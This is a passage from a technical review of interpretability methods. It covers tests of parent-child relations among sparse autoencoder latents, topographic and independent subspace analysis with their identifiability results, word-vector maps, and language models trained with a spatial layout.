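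Coverage can also miss real parent-child pairs. After full absorption, the dog and labrador latents never fire together, so their coverage is zero. *From Atoms to Trees* (2026), which organises SAE latents into a forest, cites joint firing of abstract and specialised latents as evidence of internal organisation. This evidence needs a second check to rule out false parents, and it will be weakest in SAEs with the most absorption.

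Cao and colleagues add a check based on direction. They train a linear probe to detect when the child fires, and require both the parent's and the child's atoms to be among the five closest to the probe's direction. More pairs from the Tree SAE than from the other designs passed both checks. Some pairs in its own tree still failed, and part of its advantage is expected because its loss encourages parents to point towards their children's concepts.

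The check may also reject real parents. If "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular, a probe can separate labradors from other dogs and from unrelated tokens using only the labrador direction. The probe with the widest margin uses only that direction, so its cosine with the dog atom is zero. A probe that uses the difference between average activations would include the dog direction, because most other tokens are not about dogs. Whether "dog" passes as the parent of "labrador" can therefore depend on how the probe is trained. Testing the pair on tokens labelled by breed would avoid this problem. A dog latent should fire on every breed, so its failure to fire on labradors would reveal absorption directly.

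## Topographic independent component analysis

A tree suits relations that have a direction, such as every labrador being a dog. For relations like that between food and beer, where neither is a kind of the other, topographic methods place atoms on a line, ring or grid so that related atoms are neighbours. The best-known topographic method extends independent component analysis (ICA), which Bell and Sejnowski applied to photographs. ICA has its own uniqueness theorem, which doesn't require sparsity.

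### What independence identifies

ICA assumes that each data vector x equals As, where A is a fixed matrix and the entries of s, the sources, are statistically independent. A corresponds to the dictionary and s to the code. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) showed that the data determine A, up to the order, signs and lengths of its columns, when there are no more sources than dimensions, the columns are linearly independent, and at most one source is Gaussian.

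Whitening uses the correlations in the data to rescale it so that all directions are uncorrelated and have variance 1. This leaves only a rotation unknown. Correlations can't determine the rotation, because uncorrelated variables of equal variance stay uncorrelated however we rotate them.

Suppose we get the rotation of two unit-variance sources wrong by 45° and recover y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. These are uncorrelated, and if they were also independent, y₁²y₂² would average 1. For sources with a Laplace distribution it averages 2.5, so we can detect the mistake. For Gaussian sources it averages exactly 1, and we can't detect the mistake from this or any other statistic.

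*A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* gives a short proof based on second derivatives. The joint log density of independent variables is a sum of single-variable functions, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. If g₁ and g₂ are the log densities of the two sources, the mixed derivative after the 45° error is ½(g₁″(s₁) − g₂″(s₂)). This is zero everywhere only if both second derivatives equal the same constant, which makes both sources Gaussian.

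Unlike the dictionary learning theorems, Comon's theorem allows atoms to overlap strongly, as long as they are linearly independent. But it requires full statistical independence between features, which "dog" and "labrador" violate, and it doesn't cover overcomplete dictionaries.

### More sources than dimensions

SAEs are usually overcomplete. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* describes SAEs for GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations with between 768 and nearly 100,000 latents. Only the smallest has as many latents as the activations have dimensions, which is the case Comon's theorem covers.

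The dictionary can still be identifiable when there are more sources than dimensions. Eriksson and Koivunen showed in 2004 that it is identifiable if every source is non-Gaussian and no two atoms are parallel. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) gives a necessary and sufficient condition.

Even knowing A exactly doesn't give us the code. As with one-pass encoders, no linear map recovers all the sources, so choosing among the codes that fit again requires sparsity or some other assumption. The theorems also assume that we know the exact distribution of the data, which no finite sample provides. They are encouraging about recovering the dictionary in principle, but they don't make an SAE's output trustworthy.

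### Independent subspaces

Cardoso relaxed the independence assumption in 1998 by dividing the sources into groups. Sources in the same group may depend on each other, but different groups must be independent. The data can then identify at most the subspace that each group spans, not the individual atoms, because any invertible change of basis within a group leaves the groups independent. Theis proved in 2006 that the subspaces themselves are unique if no group can be split into smaller independent parts and the data have no independent Gaussian part.

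This condition resembles Engels and colleagues' definition of an irreducible feature, but they also count a feature as reducible if its parts are never active together. Independence analysis can't separate such parts. Seven mutually exclusive weekdays are strongly dependent, so the method would put them in one subspace whether they are seven separate features or points on a continuous circle.

Hyvärinen and Hoyer, in *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, add the assumption that the probability of a group's coefficients depends only on their length. One of their choices is

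log p(z_g) = −α‖z_g‖ + β,

where α and β are constants. Apart from these constants, the negative log-likelihood of a code is the group lasso penalty. Independent subspace analysis is thus a probabilistic model for the same preference, restricted to as many atoms as dimensions.

They applied it to patches of 16 × 16 pixels from wildlife photographs. They reduced the patches to 160 dimensions and divided that space into 40 four-dimensional subspaces. The four atoms in a subspace had about the same orientation and fineness of detail and nearly the same position, but differed in phase, which is the position of the light and dark stripes within the pattern.

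These subspaces resemble complex cells, the neurons in V1 that respond to an edge of a given orientation wherever it falls within a small region. If two atoms differ in phase by a quarter of a cycle, a grating with phase φ gives them coefficients proportional to cos φ and sin φ. The squares of these coefficients add up to a constant, so the length of the pair doesn't depend on phase. Earlier models needed image sequences, or patches from neighbouring places, to learn this invariance. Hyvärinen and Hoyer learned it from patches drawn at random, which shows that still images contain enough information. The model learns which atoms share a subspace, but it assumes that the cell's output is the length of a projection.

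### Shared variance without correlated values

Topographic ICA replaces separate groups with overlapping neighbourhoods. In *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001) observe that the components ICA finds in real data are often clearly dependent. They use this remaining dependence to determine which components belong near each other.

The dependence in question is a correlation of energies, meaning squared coefficients. Suppose two components share a random scale σ:

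s₁ = σz₁ and s₂ = σz₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let σ² be 0 half the time and 2 the other half. The two components then switch on and off together, but knowing the sign of one gives no information about the sign of the other. Their product averages zero, so their values are uncorrelated. The product of their squares averages 2, compared with 1 for independent components. In general, the covariance of the energies equals the variance of σ².

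In the full model, each component has its own scale, made from hidden variables uₖ that neighbouring components share:

σᵢ = φ(Σₖ h(i, k)uₖ).

The neighbourhood function h(i, k) can be 1 if positions i and k are close on the map and 0 otherwise, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. Components whose neighbourhoods don't overlap are independent. The model is ordinary ICA if each neighbourhood contains a single component, and independent subspace analysis if the neighbourhoods are separate blocks. When the zᵢ are Gaussian, a varying scale also makes each component sparse, since its kurtosis is three times the variance of σᵢ².

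### An overlapping group penalty

The exact likelihood requires an integral over all the hidden variables, which has no closed form. Hyvärinen and colleagues replace √(Σₖ h(i, k)uₖ) in one part of it with the contribution of component i's own hidden variable. This gives a lower bound on the likelihood. For T samples it is

Σₜ Σⱼ G(Σᵢ h(i, j)(wᵢ·xₜ)²) + T log|det W|,

where W is the inverse of A and wᵢ is its row i. With G(y) = −α√y + β, the first term is minus a group lasso penalty on z = Wx, with one group for each position on the map:

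Σⱼ √(Σᵢ h(i, j)zᵢ²).

Suppose the atoms lie on a long ring and each group contains three neighbouring atoms. The table shows how the penalty for two active atoms, each with a coefficient of 1, depends on the distance between them.

| Positions of the two active atoms | ℓ1 norm | Topographic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Next to each other | 2 | 4.83 |
| One inactive atom between them | 2 | 5.41 |
| Far apart | 2 | 6 |

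The penalty therefore favours activity in local patches. It also tends to fill small gaps between active atoms. If only one or two inactive atoms separate two active ones, every group containing one of those inactive atoms already has an active member. Giving such an atom a small coefficient adds almost nothing to the penalty, as with a parent under the tree penalty, so the atom tends to become active. In an SAE, this could activate latents whose features are barely present.

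The determinant in the likelihood is defined only when W is square. Dictionary learning avoids the determinant by adding the same kind of penalty to a reconstruction error, as in *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity*. That version allows more atoms than dimensions. Its results on photographs were similar to those of topographic ICA, according to a later comparison.

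### Maps learned from photographs

Hyvärinen and colleagues first tested their approximation on artificial data with 20 components on a ring. The algorithm recovered the components and their order from several random starts, but they had given it the correct neighbourhood function. With neighbourhoods that were too small, it found only a patchy order. Somewhat larger neighbourhoods unexpectedly helped.

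They then used photographs, with 160 atoms on a grid whose opposite edges join. The atoms looked like those of Olshausen and Field, and neighbours had similar positions and orientations. Fineness of detail also influenced the layout with 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, but had little effect with 5 × 5. A smaller, cross-shaped neighbourhood hardly ordered the atoms at all. The map therefore depends on the neighbourhood the user chooses as well as on the images.

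Neighbouring atoms had very different phases, so summing the energies in a neighbourhood should give a unit that responds similarly whatever the phase, like a complex cell. In the first maps, the sums still depended too much on phase. Hyvärinen and colleagues suspected that 160 atoms were too few for their properties to change smoothly across the map, so they repeated the experiment with 32 × 32 pixel patches and a 25 × 25 grid of atoms. As the phase of a test pattern varied, a neighbourhood's weakest response was now usually at least half its strongest. Neighbourhoods were also less sensitive to shifts than single atoms, and about as selective for orientation.

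This partly accounts for the complex cells that Olshausen and Field left unexplained in 1996. One principle, that neighbours should be active together, produces both the layout and the invariance. However, the model fits the data imperfectly. The correlation between energies fell with distance on the map, as the model predicts, but then levelled off above zero.

A topographic map may benefit the cortex by placing neurons that interact close together, which shortens the wiring between them. Hyvärinen and colleagues call such arguments "quite speculative", and an SAE has no wiring to shorten. The main benefit for SAEs would be that a person could see from the map which latents are related.

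### When the layout gets stuck

Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues (2013), in *Correlated topographic analysis*, found that the layout is harder to learn than the atoms. Their method extends topographic ICA to neighbours whose values are correlated as well as their energies. Apart from a smooth approximation to the absolute value, its penalty on a ring is

Σᵢ (|zᵢ| + |zᵢ − zᵢ₊₁|),

so neighbours should have similar coefficients, including their signs.

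Optimising this objective from a random start gave an almost random order. A run that started from the true solution stayed close to it and reached a better objective value. Gradient steps from the random start couldn't find this better layout, because moving a misplaced atom across the map means passing through positions where it fits even worse.

Their remedy has three steps:

1. Run ordinary ICA to find the components.
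2. Rearrange the components, and flip their signs, to lower the part of the penalty that compares neighbours.
3. Optimise the whole objective from there.

The second step is a kind of travelling salesman problem. The algorithm keeps only one partial route for each possible last stop, so it can miss the best order. In simulations, it still worked far better than gradient steps alone. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of components, which would be a serious obstacle for an SAE with tens of thousands of latents.

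Sasaki and colleagues compared the methods on 20 artificial components, after adding a similar rearranging step to topographic ICA. Topographic ICA failed to find the components' order when neighbours had correlated values but almost uncorrelated energies. The new method found it when the values, the energies or both were correlated. It was worse at recovering the components themselves when their values were uncorrelated, presumably because its penalty forces neighbours to be correlated.

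The assumption also changed the atoms. On photographs, topographic ICA gives neighbouring atoms unrelated phases, whereas correlated topographic analysis produced mostly edges (light on one side and dark on the other) and few bars. As with the shapes of Olshausen and Field's atoms, this result partly reflects the prior.

Sasaki and colleagues ran their method on the outputs of 144 simulated complex cells responding to photographs. They obtained long contours, units that respond to the ends of lines, and star-like patterns, each in its own part of the map. As a control, they replaced the photographs with Gaussian noise that had the same covariance. The contours and line-end units disappeared but the stars remained, so the stars come from the simulated cells rather than the photographs. Heap and colleagues' random transformers are the same kind of control for SAEs.

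### Maps of word meanings

Word vectors are the closest these methods have come to language model activations, though each word has one fixed vector regardless of context. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, ran ordinary ICA on 300-dimensional word vectors and measured the remaining dependence between components. The product of the energies averaged 1.93 for a component about dishes and one about beer. For the dishes component and one about philosophers and other scholars, it averaged 0.99, almost exactly the value for independent components.

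They asked a language model which of two components was more closely related to a third, using the top five words of each. It chose the component with the highest energy correlation in 69% of comparisons and one with a low correlation in 27%. Energy correlation therefore predicts relatedness in meaning, but with many errors. It also seems to measure shared subject matter. For example, food and beer appear together in texts about meals, but that doesn't make them coordinates of one feature.

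Learning the map together with the components has worked less well. Sasaki and colleagues built vectors for 200,000 words from adjacent words in Wikipedia, reduced the vectors to 60 dimensions and arranged 60 components on a ring. Some neighbouring components made sense together, such as those for comics and for bands. In the best of their method's nine runs, neighbouring components were more similar than in the best run of topographic ICA (p = 0.045), but the worst of the nine did not differ significantly from that same topographic ICA run (p = 0.16).

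*Axis Tour* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2024) provides a more direct test. It runs ordinary ICA, then uses a travelling salesman solver to order the components so that similar ones are next to each other. Each component is represented by the average vector of its top 100 words. One stretch of the ordering runs from eastern Europe through Germany, France, Canada and Australia to English counties and then football.

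They compared this with topographic ICA on the same 300-dimensional vectors, using a narrow and a wide neighbourhood. The table gives the average cosine between adjacent components within runs of ten. For the last column, they re-sorted each run by skewness, which measures how lopsided a component's values are and has little to do with meaning.

| Method | Learned order | Each run re-sorted |
|---|---|---|
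| Axis Tour | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Topographic ICA, narrow | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Topographic ICA, wide | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Re-sorting removes more than half of Axis Tour's similarity but much less of the narrow version's. Topographic ICA therefore seems to group related components into clusters without ordering them smoothly. The wide version shows no benefit from its order.

Many of topographic ICA's components also had top words with no evident theme, including obscure names and web addresses. The penalty may be the cause, because within one neighbourhood it depends only on the total energy, so it constrains the exact direction of each atom less than ordinary ICA does. Axis Tour can't damage the components, because it only reorders them. It also did better than topographic ICA on most tests of compressed word vectors.

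### Relations that do not fit a grid

A topographic map gives every component neighbours, so even with a perfect optimiser, a component unrelated to the rest will get arbitrary ones. Hyvärinen and colleagues tested the method on recordings of magnetic fields from the brain, with the components arranged on a ring. Signals from biting formed a consistent cluster, but the heartbeat appeared next to the signal from a digital watch lying a metre from the scanner, a pairing that disappeared in other runs.

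Other components have more relatives than can fit beside them. The general latent in the previous section's wide-tree example has 63 specific latents under it, but a position on a square grid has only eight immediate neighbours, so at most eight of the 63 can be next to it. The number of positions within r steps grows like r² on a grid, while the number of nodes within r steps in a branching tree grows exponentially. A ring has even less room, since each position has only two immediate neighbours. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that adjacent components in their order tend to be similar, but similar components may still be far apart.

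Hyvärinen and colleagues chose two dimensions only because a flat map is easy to look at, and left open how many dimensions natural images would need. They kept the neighbourhood function fixed and suggested learning it in future work. A graph is more flexible than a fixed map because each latent can have as many relations as the data support. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) learns a graph over SAE latents, in which a latent can have no parent, one parent or several, and uses it to guide further training of the dictionary.

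### What a topographic SAE would need

No published SAE appears to have been trained with a neighbourhood penalty on a map of latents. The idea is plausible because SAE latents have the leftover dependence that topographic ICA uses. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that latents for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B fire together in clusters, especially in small SAEs, and that the clusters map out interpretable subspaces. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry?* reports that a group of latents can jointly reconstruct a curved shape that no single latent covers. *Geometry of features in mechanistic interpretability* proposes imposing geometric structure on SAE latents, because dictionary learning leaves their geometry unexplained.

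The statistical model would have to change, because most SAEs have nonnegative codes. In the earlier example of a shared scale, the values were uncorrelated only because their signs were random. If z₁ and z₂ are Gaussian, taking absolute values raises the correlation between s₁ and s₂ from 0 to 0.47. In an SAE, ordinary correlation would therefore detect much of the dependence that topographic ICA can detect only through energies. Correlated topographic analysis is the closer match in this respect.

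Both penalties would also reward duplicate atoms. On the ring with groups of three, one latent with a coefficient of 1 has a topographic penalty of 3. Replacing it with two adjacent copies, each with a coefficient of 0.5, gives the same reconstruction but lowers the topographic penalty to 2.41 and the penalty of Sasaki and colleagues from 3 to 2. Topographic ICA avoids this because it keeps its filters perpendicular after whitening, but an overcomplete SAE can't keep all its atoms perpendicular. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* describes the same failure with pairs of latents. The same partial remedy, keeping nearby atoms perpendicular, might help here.

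Some related latents never fire together. These are a harder problem, and Rosenblum and colleagues' method for learning blocks also handles them poorly. The topographic penalty falls only when neighbours are active on the same input, so placing a latent for Monday next to one for Tuesday doesn't lower it. Bhalla and colleagues' Ising model can group such latents, so it would be a better guide to the layout.

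The results on word vectors favour ordering the latents of a finished SAE over training an SAE with a topographic map. Ordering them afterwards would leave the dictionary intact and take much less compute. A fair test would repeat the layout after shuffling each latent's activity separately across tokens, which preserves how often each latent fires but destroys its relations to other latents. The optimiser will find some order even in the shuffled data, so only an improvement over that order would be evidence of structure.

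### Language models with a built-in map

Some language models are trained with a spatial layout. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, gave the units of a transformer positions on a two-dimensional sheet and trained it to predict the next token while keeping activity spatially smooth. The units formed clusters that responded to related kinds of text, and these clusters resembled those in the brain's language areas. *Topoformer* (2025) also aims for a brain-like layout, using spatial querying and reweighting.

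Topographic ICA looks for relations that already exist in the data, while the smoothness loss in models like TopoLM changes the network so that its units have a spatial order. Clusters in TopoLM are therefore no evidence that the units of an ordinary language model have a hidden spatial order. TopoLM's resemblance to the brain is more informative, because the loss rewards smoothness without specifying which kinds of text should cluster.

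Such training could still make a network easier to interpret, but early evidence is mixed. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza trained vision transformers on images from 100 categories, varying the weight of a loss that favours a spatial layout. The circuits responsible for the networks' behaviour became more concentrated, but individual neurons were no more likely to respond to only one concept.
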